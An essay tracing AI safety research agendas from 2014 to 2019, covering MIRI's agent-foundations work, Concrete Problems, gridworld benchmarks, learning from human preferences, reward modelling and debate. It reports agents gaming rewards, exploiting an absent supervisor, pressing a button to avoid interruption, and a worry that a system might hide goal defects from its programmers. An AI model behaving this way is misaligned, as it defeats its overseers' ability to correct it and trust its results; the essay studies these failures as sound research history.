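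MIRI was more doubtful about aligning prosaic AGI, but its list depended more, and more openly, on a forecast that AGI would resemble deep learning. Taylor's first assumption in her talk was that future systems would probably still rely heavily on something like deep learning. A footnote gives the weaker alternative that AGI may be mostly unlike machine learning, but that the machine-learning aspects are easier to study now and unlikely to become completely irrelevant. Taylor wasn't confident in her assumptions, but she thought they were plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives.

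Jacob Steinhardt, who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, had argued for this kind of research a year earlier without assuming prosaic AGI. In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015), he argued that AI deserves as much attention to safety as a bridge does and, more tentatively, that it also needs extra precautions. He described machine-learning models as opaque and fragile when conditions changed, citing a program for recognising names in text that was 92% accurate on one dataset and 58% accurate on another that looked similar. He thought research that reduced long-term risks would often make existing systems more useful too.

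*Concrete Problems* acknowledges informal writing by two of its authors as an inspiration. One source was Christiano's blog, and the other was very probably Steinhardt's essay. Both the essay and the paper make the comparison with ordinary engineering and express the hope that one piece of research can serve near-term and long-term purposes.

But Steinhardt also gave reasons to doubt that experiments would be enough. He thought an AI's abilities might change too quickly for the usual trial and error. Like Yudkowsky, he thought that experience reveals false beliefs much more reliably than wrong values. These are good reasons to start experiments early, while mistakes still do little harm, but they also make it risky to rely on the results once systems are much stronger.

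### Two rules for choosing problems

MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement that accompanied the list on 27 July 2016, contrasts two rules for choosing among long-term safety problems. MIRI described its 2014 agenda as starting with the least understood problems, because these would probably need the most work and were the most likely to change how researchers saw everything else. It described *Concrete Problems* as starting with the problems most applicable to current systems, because these were the easiest to connect to existing research.

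Amodei gave a similar account of his priorities in Conn's transcript. He had read Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and thought their extreme scenarios were roughly what would happen if a system more powerful than humans had the problems on his list. He was glad someone was thinking about those scenarios, and called his difference with those researchers "tactical". He wanted to test whether a system had a problem, find out which parts of it were real, and try again.

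This approach also made it easier to recruit colleagues. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complained that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical, and wanted to ground the concerns in real machine-learning research. Amodei said his paper was received better than he expected. Even Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had publicly criticised worries about long-term AI risk, praised it. Amodei thought many such critics had objected mainly to vagueness, because they couldn't see how anyone would work on the risk. His paper gave them problems they could write papers about.

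Researchers who start with the least understood problems may work for years without any sign that they are on the wrong track, while those who start with problems that current systems can demonstrate may leave the decisive one until last. For example, Taylor and colleagues worried that a system might hide a defect in its goals if it realised that its programmers would repair the defect. Researchers could not observe this behaviour in the agents that learned to play Atari games in 2016, because those agents had no representation of their programmers.

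Problems that suit current systems may also become outdated quickly. In 2021 Schulman and Steinhardt, who had worked on *Concrete Problems*, helped write a new roadmap, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). It divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and the hazards of deployment, partly in response to challenges that recent large models had introduced. Having to revise a list every five years is a minor drawback if researchers learn something useful in the meantime, but it would be a much more serious one if a dangerous system arrived between revisions.

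### Why Taylor stopped

MIRI's machine-learning list was a compromise between the two rules. Its problems were closer to machine learning than those in the 2014 agenda, but they concerned systems far more advanced than any that existed. In 2017 Taylor wrote a personal account of why she was no longer working on these problems.

Progress had been slow. She had developed some concrete ideas about inductive ambiguity identification, but they now looked like a dead end, though she wasn't highly confident of that. She and her colleagues understood many of the other problems slightly better, but still only vaguely, and hadn't found solutions. Although she was officially in charge of the programme, she had mostly worked on other things, including MIRI's theory of logical uncertainty and why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed. She thought this had probably been the right decision.

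Taylor thought the main obstacle was that the problems were very hard, which she blamed on how she had selected them. She had included a problem if it seemed important and a solution seemed plausible. Usually there was an existing method with a known flaw and a vague intuition that something better was possible, perhaps because humans do it differently. For example, most people who want a sandwich won't settle for a picture of one, which suggests that a mind can have goals about the world itself. But this gives researchers very little idea how to build such a mind. In logical uncertainty, by contrast, researchers had a strong intuition that some method ought to work given enough time, and they had made more progress.

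The problems also had no clear standard for a solution. Researchers working on the 2014 agenda could often recognise a good answer by its mathematics, but it wasn't clear that the problem of environmental goals could be stated precisely in mathematical terms. Taylor strongly preferred theory to experiments, but found that pure theory didn't get her far with these problems. She came to believe that some of the central problems in AI safety were philosophically hard, and that researchers would have to change their concepts considerably before they could choose the right things to formalise.

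Taylor had also become more doubtful about the value of making research understandable to outsiders, which she had originally counted in the list's favour. Understandable research can attract more people, money and prestige. But people outside the field are worse at telling good alignment research from bad, so researchers who need their approval are under pressure to do worse work. She still thought that being understandable was a weak advantage overall, but didn't plan to give it much weight when choosing projects.

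If she is right, the warm reception that pleased Amodei was only weak evidence that he had chosen the right problems. Experiments can reduce this difficulty, because outsiders can easily check whether an agent broke any vases, though they would find it much harder to judge whether we can learn anything about a superhuman system from an agent that avoids vases.

Taylor's experience is poor evidence that machine learning is the wrong setting for safety research. Her team was small, she spent most of her time on other work, and her approach turned out not to suit the problems. Her paper had suggested experiments, such as putting exploitable glitches in Atari-like games and looking for agents that score well without using them. A team that preferred experiments might have made more progress.

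A better explanation is that MIRI had described its concerns in machine-learning terms but still wanted the kind of solution a mathematician would accept. The problems in *Concrete Problems* weren't much more precise than MIRI's, but each came with something researchers could build and measure, and experiments on several of them soon followed. Taylor thought every agenda she knew of, including *Concrete Problems* and Christiano's, either contained seemingly impossible problems or ignored large parts of AI safety. Researchers can make steady progress on the problems they know how to measure while nobody works on the most dangerous one.

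## From problem lists to experiments, 2017 to 2019

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI wrote five papers on several of these problems. Each paper starts from a worry about very capable AI and replaces it with a smaller problem that people could study using the systems of the time. Four report new experiments, and the fifth sets out a research plan.

### Toy worlds with a hidden score

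For *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues built nine small games covering eight problems, with "the safety of very powerful artificial agents" in mind. In each game, an agent moves one square at a time on a grid no larger than ten by ten. In several, its reward is 50 points for reaching a goal, minus one point for every step. A second score, hidden from the agent, measures how well it does what the designers want. In five of the games the two scores differ, so an agent can earn a high reward without doing what they want. In the other four the scores are the same, and the difficulty is earning a high score when something unusual happens.

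One game stands in for the worry that an AI will resist being switched off. The agent's route passes through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption freezes it until the game ends. A button away from the route disables the interruption. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the game, the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points, while pressing the button first takes 12 steps and earns 38. But a frozen agent keeps losing a point per step up to the limit of 100, so the average reward for leaving the button alone is:

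(0.5 × 42) + (0.5 × −100) = −29

Pressing the button earns the agent 67 more points on average. The hidden score counts only the games without an interruption, and on that score an agent that leaves the button alone gets 42 points, while one that presses it gets 38.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on these games. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow ignored it, as earlier theory had predicted for algorithms of its type. It did so only because the researchers had changed their program to learn from the move the agent actually made instead of the one it had tried to make.

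Both algorithms did badly on the hidden score in the other four games of this kind, one on side effects, one on absent supervisors and two on reward gaming. In the side-effects game, they pushed a box into a corner, where nobody could get it out, because that route was two steps shorter. In a game that researchers at MIRI helped to develop, a supervisor punishes a shortcut but is absent half the time, and both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. In a boat race, they moved back and forth over one square, which earned as many points as going round the track. When their reward depended on how many tomato plants looked watered, they put a bucket over their heads that made every plant look watered. They also coped poorly with surprises. When the researchers moved a bridge over a lake of lava by one square after training, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5, and in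 some cases they ran straight at the lava.

As Leike and colleagues say, the failures on the hidden score were to be expected, because neither algorithm could find out what its designers wanted. The games were useful mainly as a common test for later methods. They leave out most of what would make a capable system dangerous. A2C presses the button only because it has learned that stepping on a certain square leads to more points, without any understanding that the button is part of an off switch or that anyone might want to use one. A system that resists shutdown because it understands its operators' plans could find ways around a remedy that works on A2C.

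The researchers also left out scalable oversight and reward learning because they found them harder to turn into grids. But they thought reward learning might be a general remedy if an agent could learn a reward that matched the hidden score. Three of the researchers had already helped test a way of doing this.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

In Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the long-term worry is that the objectives people give to AI systems won't match their values. The smaller problem is how to teach an agent a task that people can recognise when they see it but can't demonstrate or write down as a formula. The method has three parts, which run at the same time:

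1. An agent acts in a game or simulation and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, but its reward comes from a second network, the reward model.
2. The program picks two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person says which is better. She can also call them equal or say that she can't compare them.
3. The program adjusts the reward model so that it predicts the person's choices better.

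The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip. If r_A is the total for clip A and r_B the total for clip B, then the predicted probability that the person prefers A is:

P(A preferred) = exp(r_A) ÷ (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Suppose the clips show a simulated one-legged robot, and the reward model gives a total of 2 to clip A and 1 to clip B. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. The person chooses B, which the model gave a probability of 27%. The loss for one comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen clip, so here it is 1.31. If the person had chosen A, it would have been 0.31. Gradient descent changes the reward model's weights to reduce the loss. If the totals move to 1.6 and 1.4, the predicted probability of A falls to 55% and the loss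 to 0.80. The agent will then get relatively more reward than before for behaving as it did in clip B.

Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

People make careless mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% in the example to 71%. This allowance matters more when the totals are further apart. If they differed by 10, a single mistake would produce a loss of 10 under the plain formula, but no more than about 3 with the allowance. The allowance doesn't help if people make the same mistake consistently. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for such methods, notes that the formula can lead to poor conclusions about what people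 prefer because it ignores systematic bias.

Most experiments used tasks that already had a programmed reward. The researchers hid that reward from the agent and used it only to measure success. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the real reward. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the game's score with a similar algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Q*bert, it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each task had only one training run with human feedback, so small differences between tasks mean little.

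The method also worked on tasks with no programmed reward. The researchers taught the one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

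An Atari run cost about $25 in computing, and 5,000 comparisons would have cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. The comparisons would therefore have more than doubled the cost of training, which is a heavy tax by Christiano's standard for a competitive system. But a developer who spends a million times as much on computing may not need a million times as many comparisons, so the tax could shrink as systems grow.

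The experiment left out anything the judge couldn't see. The original robotics tasks penalised large torques (twisting forces at the joints), but the researchers removed this penalty because torque isn't visible in a video. A robot that looked graceful while wearing out its joints would therefore have scored well with the judges. Removing the penalty was reasonable for a first test, but it also removed a small example of the harder problem that Taylor and colleagues had called informed oversight.

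### From robots to language

By 2019 OpenAI had GPT-2, a language model that could write passable prose. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the same method to a version with 774 million weights. They thought people would need language to express complex values to an AI, and that an AI would need it to help people supervise its work. They chose much more modest tasks, in which the model had to continue a passage from a book in a happy or vividly descriptive style, or summarise news articles and Reddit posts.

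A person now chose the best of four texts, so the formula had four terms below the line instead of two. There was also a new danger, because a model that only maximises the learned reward can drift into incoherent text that happens to score well. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

training reward = reward model's score − β × log(new model's probability of the text ÷ original model's probability)

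With β at 0.1, the value used for news articles, a text that scores 2 but has become 20 times more likely loses 0.3, leaving a reward of 1.7.

The style tasks needed no more than 5,000 comparisons. Labellers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for happy passages and 86% for descriptive ones. The summaries seemed even more successful. After 60,000 comparisons, labellers preferred them to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news.

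Ziegler and colleagues found that the model mostly copied. It took 71% of its summary sentences whole from the source when summarising Reddit posts, and 98% when summarising news articles. Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, and 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries made only claims that the source supported, compared with 6 of 30 on each task for the untrained model. But this doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to good summaries by people. The researchers suspected that some labellers looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. They had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and didn't catch the problem during training. Labellers also slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summary.

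The researchers and the labellers chose the same best Reddit summary only 46% of the time, although the researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time. The reward model had learned to favour what the labellers chose, which differed slightly from what the researchers had asked for.

This is a mild version of the long-term worry, and it arose in a task that any patient reader can judge. The experiment did not cover tasks too hard for even a patient reader to judge, and it involved no intention to mislead, since copying was just behaviour that earned reward.

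### Helping the judge

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed using trained agents to help people evaluate AI systems' work when they can't do so unaided. People would first train a simple agent with ordinary feedback. That agent would help them evaluate a more capable one, which would help them evaluate the next, and so on. To train an AI to write fantasy novels, for example, a person would have assistants that summarised the plot, followed the characters' development and checked the grammar. The scheme is a form of iterated amplification, but the human judges results instead of showing how to reason.

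Reward modeling assumes that a system can learn what people intend accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing one. The second assumption is plausible for a lot of work. For example, finding a route that visits every point on a map exactly once can take a very long time, but checking one is easy. The second assumption fails for bare yes-or-no answers, because the judge may have to solve the problem to know which answer is right, so Leike and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation as well.

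Leike's team ran no new experiments but presented results from a 2018 study of Atari games by Ibarz and colleagues. When those researchers trained a new agent on a finished reward model without updating the model further, the agent's predicted reward kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed. The learned reward matched the real one well in some games, such as Q*bert, and poorly in others, such as Breakout. Leike's team called reward gaming "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

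The plan left out the question of whose preferences an AI should follow, and it was an open question whether mistakes would build up along the chain of assistants. If each of 20 stages kept 98% of what mattered from the stage before and nobody corrected the losses, only about 67% would remain after the last.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a debate in which two copies of an AI answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which copy said the most true and useful things. If one recommends a holiday in Bali, the other can reply that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The scheme depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

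A debate about counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge might settle a question she couldn't answer herself. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose Alice says there are 173. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice divides it again, and after ten halvings they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers problems that need a manageable amount of memory but may take an enormous amount of time.

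They tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image and each named a digit, one honestly and one falsely. The debaters then took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that could see nothing else. The judge, a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels, decided which of the two claims fitted better.

| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar keeps one story | Debate, liar may change story |
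|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The percentages show how often the judge, or the honest debater, was right. The honest debater had an advantage in every version, but a much larger one when the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. Successful lies tended to exploit a rule that debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest debater therefore couldn't show that a 5 wasn't an 8 by pointing to the empty space where the 8's other lines would be.

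In this experiment the debaters knew more than the judge but weren't better at reasoning. They couldn't lie about a pixel, and the judge had no prejudices or feelings to exploit. The researchers also made a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, but used it only informally. They worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear, and admitted that training a superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous.

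Much of that gap remained seven years later. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists four things a developer would have to show before relying on debate to stop an AI from sabotaging research. The AI must be good at the debate game, being good at it must imply being mostly honest, the honesty must last once the AI is in use, and the AI's job must tolerate a few errors. The digit experiment gives a little evidence for the second of these and almost none for the others.

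### How far the prosaic premise explains the choices

These papers can be read as prosaic alignment put into practice. Christiano and Amodei, who had both worked on *Concrete Problems*, co-wrote three of the five (on preferences, debate and language). Jan Leike, Shane Legg and Miljan Martic of DeepMind also co-wrote three (on preferences, gridworlds and reward modelling). All five researchers worked together on the preference paper, which gave the ideas a way to spread.

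But co-authorship doesn't show which idea they shared. Amodei had told Baum in 2016 that he wanted problems he could test, and he could have wanted that regardless of how he thought AGI would arrive. The technique is also older than Christiano's essay. Christiano and colleagues cite work on learning from preferences going back to 2011, and say their main contribution was to scale it up to deep reinforcement learning.

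The researchers' stated reasons are better evidence. Irving and colleagues stress that debate doesn't restrict how the agents are built, which matters because safe methods need to compete with unsafe ones. In the reward-modelling plan, Leike and colleagues want aligned agents to be "economical", so that nobody has an incentive to build unaligned ones, and they count it as an advantage that developers can plug in a more capable agent later. This is very close to Christiano's recipe for turning the products of ordinary AI research into aligned systems. Someone who expected AGI to need a completely different design would have much less reason to want this feature.

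The plan also explains why it sets aside MIRI's 2014 agenda. It says the agenda's problems are largely independent of any particular approach to AI, and that even formal solutions would leave a gap between the theory and aligning agents in practice. It describes the work as useful mainly for the intuitions it provides.

None of the five papers focuses on decision theory, logical uncertainty or reasoning about successors. The closest is a gridworld where an agent can drink whisky that makes most of its later moves random. Two of MIRI's other concerns, correction and the learning of values, appear repeatedly. The prosaic premise explains this difference, which importance alone can't, since both kinds of problem mattered to MIRI. If AGI will be a large trained network, its builders need good training methods before they need a theory of ideal reasoning.

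Testability explains the same pattern about equally well. Researchers could easily see whether an Atari agent was playing Pong, but they couldn't train one to show good or bad logical uncertainty. The two explanations differ on problems that are important for prosaic AGI but hard to test. The gridworlds team left out scalable oversight because it didn't fit in a gridworld, so testability seems to have been the deciding factor there. Irving's team worked on debate even though language models were still too weak to test it properly, and offered theory and a toy experiment instead. In that case the premise, or at least a concern with superhuman systems, seems to have mattered more.

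The laboratories also had ordinary reasons to want this research. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" and "Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling" both present missing reward functions as an obstacle to using reinforcement learning on real tasks. Even a company with no interest in superintelligence would want to remove that obstacle, and companies later used learning from human preferences to train chatbots. Conferences may also have influenced the work. The preference paper appeared at one of the main machine-learning conferences, and reviewers know how to assess its comparisons with programmed rewards. But its only evidence for novel behaviours is videos, and "AI Safety via Debate" spends pages on reasons why its idea might fail, which would be odd choices if the researchers were writing mainly for reviewers.

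The premise probably explains these researchers' criteria for a solution better than their choice of experiments. They wanted methods that would keep working as deep learning improved and would add little overhead. Within those criteria, they seem to have chosen tasks they could measure on the machines they had. Much of the work would also make sense to someone who accepted only Bensinger's weaker claim, that machine learning is a useful place to study alignment.

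### What fits a benchmark

Two sets of critics have argued that this kind of research narrowed what people mean by safety. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe match three problems from the 2016 list to real cases in which AI did harm, and look for parts of each case that the framework handles badly. Because the framework defines accidents by what the designer intended, researchers who use it tend to focus on the designer's objective and the point in the technical process where things went wrong. They have less reason to ask whether that objective was acceptable to the people affected, or whether anyone in the organisation had the time and authority to notice a problem.

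The gridworlds are open to this criticism because each has a hidden score that is correct by definition. In a hospital or a welfare office, people may disagree about what the score should be. The reward-modelling plan openly leaves out that disagreement, which is fair in a technical paper but harmful if everyone else does the same.

The other criticism comes from people who worry about superhuman systems. They object that each stand-in leaves out what made the original problem frightening, such as an AI that understands its overseers or pursues a goal its training didn't intend. In 2019 *Risks from Learned Optimization* described how a trained model could acquire such a goal, and even a perfect reward model wouldn't rule this out. Leike and colleagues did list a gap between the reward and the agent's behaviour, but only as one of their five challenges.

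The best reply is that experiments with stand-ins reveal mistakes that people don't find by argument. Researchers already knew in general that agents exploit flawed rewards, but few would have predicted that contractors would prefer copied sentences to good summaries, or that the researchers would fail to notice until training was over. This also partly answers Raji and Dobbe, because an ordinary machine-learning experiment was enough to reveal a failure that came from the instructions, the workers' incentives and poor quality control. The preference experiments corrected a smaller assumption. On some tasks, choosing clips at random worked better than asking people about the clips on which several reward models disagreed most, which had seemed the sensible method.

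Argument can also reveal problems that experiments miss. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that in the original scheme an honest debater might need to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, so the work could double each time the problem grew by one unit. The scheme also assumed that the systems involved no randomness. They designed new rules under which the honest side needs far fewer steps, even against a dishonest opponent who can use exponentially many. More six-pixel games would not have revealed the exponential growth, because the images were too small for it to matter.

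A stand-in can also become more realistic as AI improves. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents the gridworlds to language models as text. The prompts show the grid and the available moves but don't mention any goal, reward or safety rule, partly because a model's training data may include descriptions of the original tests. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* pairs five of the grids with realistic tasks, such as moving a database, that raise the same concerns. Unlike A2C, a language model can understand what an off switch is for, so these versions include some of what the originals left out.

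The narrowing criticism is strongest when people treat a good score as evidence that the original worry has gone away. Leike and colleagues warned in the gridworlds paper that a set of tests can reveal a problem but can't prove that there isn't one. Researchers who remember this lose little by starting with what they can measure, provided someone else is working on the rest. In 2019 few people were, and most of those at MIRI thought the missing part was an understanding of how AI systems reason, which no benchmark would supply.

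## The agent-foundations case that understanding must come first

MIRI's agent-foundations researchers wanted a theory of how AI systems reason before anyone built a powerful one. Jessica Taylor explained why in early 2017, when she compared their views with Christiano's. She listed the intuitions that would lead someone to each kind of research, without trying to prove either side right. Soares confirmed that her list for MIRI was similar to some of his own main reasons.

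Taylor thought the two sides already agreed about the danger, and also that a patch for one failure tends to lead to another. Someone could believe all this and still choose Christiano's approach. The further case for theory comes from Taylor's list and from a long research update that Nate Soares (2018) wrote with his colleagues at MIRI. It has four premises:

1. People can clear up confusions about reasoning by finding the algorithms behind them.
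2. Training a network hides those confusions inside it.
3. Without a theory of how a system reasons, nobody can say why it should be aligned.
4. A search that optimises hard for X need not produce a system that aims at X.

### Confusions and the algorithms behind them

MIRI calls this kind of work deconfusion. Soares describes it as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense", and gives infinity as an example. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By 20 he was no longer confused. He wasn't a better mathematician than those of 1700, but Georg Cantor and others had since worked out clear concepts that could be taught to him.

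When the confusion is about thinking itself, Taylor suggests looking for the algorithm that would produce that confusion. Her example is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of free will. Roughly, a person making a choice considers several options and treats each as possible, even if the laws of physics have already settled which one she will take. Someone who understands that procedure can see why the options feel open.

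Logical uncertainty is the best example of what MIRI hoped to do. A very distant digit of π that nobody has computed is already fixed, so ordinary probability theory allows only a probability of 0 or 1 that it is a 7, but a sensible person would say about 10%. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a theory called logical induction, which explains why 10% is the right answer.

The theory treats a probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Good prices are ones that no trader with an efficient strategy can exploit, where exploiting them means making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Suppose a market sells tickets on "this digit is a 7" for 0.04 each, for one distant digit after another. A trader buys 1,000 of them for 40. About a tenth of the known digits of π are 7s, so she can expect to collect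 about 100:

expected profit = 1,000 × (0.10 − 0.04) = 60

She could keep doing this forever, so the market fails the test. To pass, the market's prices have to settle near 0.10 for digits that nobody can compute in time.

The procedure for finding such prices is far too slow to be useful. Soares said machine-learning researchers weren't using logical induction and weren't supposed to. He was excited because a few years earlier nobody could write down even an impractical theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts. He called the result an interesting hint about why people say "probably" in mathematics, but not a full answer.

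This is real progress on one confusion, but reasoning as a whole may not be clarified in the same way. Taylor listed as one of Christiano's intuitions that the details of good reasoning may be as messy as biology, which has a few large principles, such as evolution, but is otherwise hard to capture in simple rules. The past success of learning algorithms, which Christiano also cited in his case for prosaic AGI, supports this view.

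In 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo gave the name "realism about rationality" to the belief that intelligence has a simple and powerful theory. He contrasted momentum, which physicists can define in an exact equation, with evolutionary fitness. Fitness is just as important to biology, but nobody can calculate it from a few basic traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its environment. Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like fitness, since human minds and neural networks are both messy. He said his essay was mainly meant to explain this position, not justify it.

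One critic replied that biologists do study fitness with mathematical models, and that a general theory should be simpler than a description of any particular case, as a theory of planets is simpler than a full account of the Earth. Another reader suggested, by contrast, that the best way to reason might be harder to describe than a mediocre one, as happens with algorithms for multiplying large tables of numbers. The standard method for tables with n rows and columns takes a number of steps proportional to n³. Faster methods need only about n^2.8 or n^2.4, but they are much more complicated.

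Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, didn't think Ngo had found the real disagreement. He already thought rationality was more like fitness than momentum, and he pointed out that evolutionary biologists still consider fitness very important. One reader objected that physics has helped engineers far more than the theory of fitness has, citing satellite navigation, which depends on relativity.

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, call this approach one of the most controversial and ambitious in the field, and note that its supporters disagree about how it would help. One hope is that clearer concepts might help the builders of an AGI predict and fix problems, which doesn't require exact equations. Another is that a precise theory might let someone build an agent whose workings they understand from the start.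 If reasoning is messy, that undermines the second hope much more than the first.

Time is a problem for both. Demski told a reader that he didn't expect better theory to arrive soon enough to affect real AI systems. He worked on it mainly because he thought AI built with current methods had very little chance of being safe. His case for theory therefore depends heavily on how unsafe current methods are.

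### What training leaves unexplained

Engineers could train a network to predict accurately which mathematical statements are true and still learn nothing about how to weigh the evidence for an unproved statement. Taylor argues that the confusion about logical uncertainty remains inside whatever the network has learned to do. Mainstream researchers could reach AGI this way without understanding the most confusing parts of intelligence.

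Engineers' lack of understanding matters most when nobody can check a system's answers. Taylor calls a task a learning problem if someone could score an answer with less than about two weeks' work. Identifying a tumour in a scan would usually qualify, but judging a plan for the next hundred years would not. Scientists reason about distant galaxies even though they can't check their claims this way, so some rules of reasoning must carry over from easy cases to hard ones. Engineers could search for an agent that does well on small tasks and hope that its rules carry over too, but they might get an agent that reasons very well in pursuit of its own ends.

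Christiano mostly agreed with this and favoured theoretical work on it, though of a different kind from MIRI's. Taylor thought this agreement was major progress in the overall dispute. But it covers only one part of MIRI's agenda, and the other parts may not belong to the problem.

MIRI often started from a perfectly rational agent with a utility function, which scores every outcome, and asked how to make that agent more realistic. This led it to problems such as decision theory. Taylor saw no clear argument that these problems were part of the one people actually face. An AI could perhaps help its user with what she wants now and leave her free to work out her deeper values later. People help each other like this all the time, though they may not have a utility function or a settled decision theory. MIRI was wary of the idea because it was vague, and suspected that the old confusions would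 return once anyone tried to make it precise. Taylor expected the idea to avoid them, but she wouldn't have been too surprised if it had proved very hard to formalise.

Soares had a more general defence of studying logical uncertainty. Any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to deal with it, so understanding how the system does this should help designers direct its thinking at the right problems. He didn't claim that ignorance of logical uncertainty would cause any particular disaster. His argument shows that an AGI must be able to reason under logical uncertainty, but not that its designers must have a theory of how, since people have always reasoned this way without one. The defence therefore depends on the third premise, that we can't trust a very powerful system unless we understand how it reasons.

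### Pointing a rocket at the Moon

Chess programs illustrate the kind of understanding Taylor had in mind. A procedure called minimax evaluates each possible move on the assumption that the opponent will make the best reply, then picks the move with the best result. If the program sacrifices a knight, its designers can explain why, because an ideal human player would do it for the same reason. Taylor thought that a similar account of general intelligence would give designers grounds to expect an AI to be aligned. Without one, they would need quite different grounds, which she found hard to imagine.

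Yudkowsky makes the same case in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue that MIRI published in 2018. It is set in a world with aeroplanes but no calculus or Newtonian mechanics. Alfonso, a sceptic, thinks a pilot who wants to reach the Moon should point the craft at it and steer as necessary. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, answers that a rocket pointed at the Moon won't get there, and nobody yet knows how to plot a course that would.

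Beth's research seems useless to Alfonso. One problem she works on is how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth for ever, assuming a perfectly round Earth with no air. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but she is alarmed that nobody can solve the cannonball problem, because anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find it easy. Another of her projects, which involves adding up smaller and smaller arrows, is the beginnings of calculus. Her names for the two problems, "tiling positions" and "logical undiscreteness", are jokes about MIRI's work on trusting successors and on logical uncertainty.

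Alfonso suspects Beth of wanting mathematical certainty. She says she is trying to get the chance of success above roughly zero, where she thinks it is now, not to raise it from 99% to 100%. She expects an idea to fail if it only sounds as though it might work. Under the best conditions, she might give an 85% chance to one that seems extremely solid and well understood.

Readers pointed out that the dialogue explains what MIRI believes but gives little reason to think that AI is like rocketry. One suggested that even in Beth's world, engineers could put a craft into orbit, notice that heading straight for the Moon wasn't working, and gather some mathematicians before the next launch. A defender of the dialogue doubted that basic research could be done so quickly. Another reader thought Yudkowsky had left out the main reason for working in advance, which is that the first serious failure with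 AGI may be final. That seems right. Engineers who miss the Moon lose a rocket and can try again, so the analogy is much more persuasive to someone who already thinks there will be no second attempt with AGI.

Even a correct theory might not be enough. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* accepts that Newtonian mechanics would have been very useful to the planners of the first Moon landing, but points out that they had many other problems to solve. One critic compared MIRI to tenth-century Chinese philosophers using what they knew about fire arrows to do safety research for the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. A defender thought MIRI was more like Chinese mathematicians studying calculus and gravity. It is very hard for the researchers themselves to tell which comparison is right, and Beth admits that nobody can be sure in advance which questions will matter.

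### Dewey's doubts

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, assessed MIRI's theoretical research in 2017. He focused on what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", which covers the four parts of the 2014 agenda that deal with reasoning and decision-making. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case for it, but came back to the simple argument that designers who don't understand what they are doing will make many mistakes, and that even a minor mistake in an advanced AI could be catastrophic.

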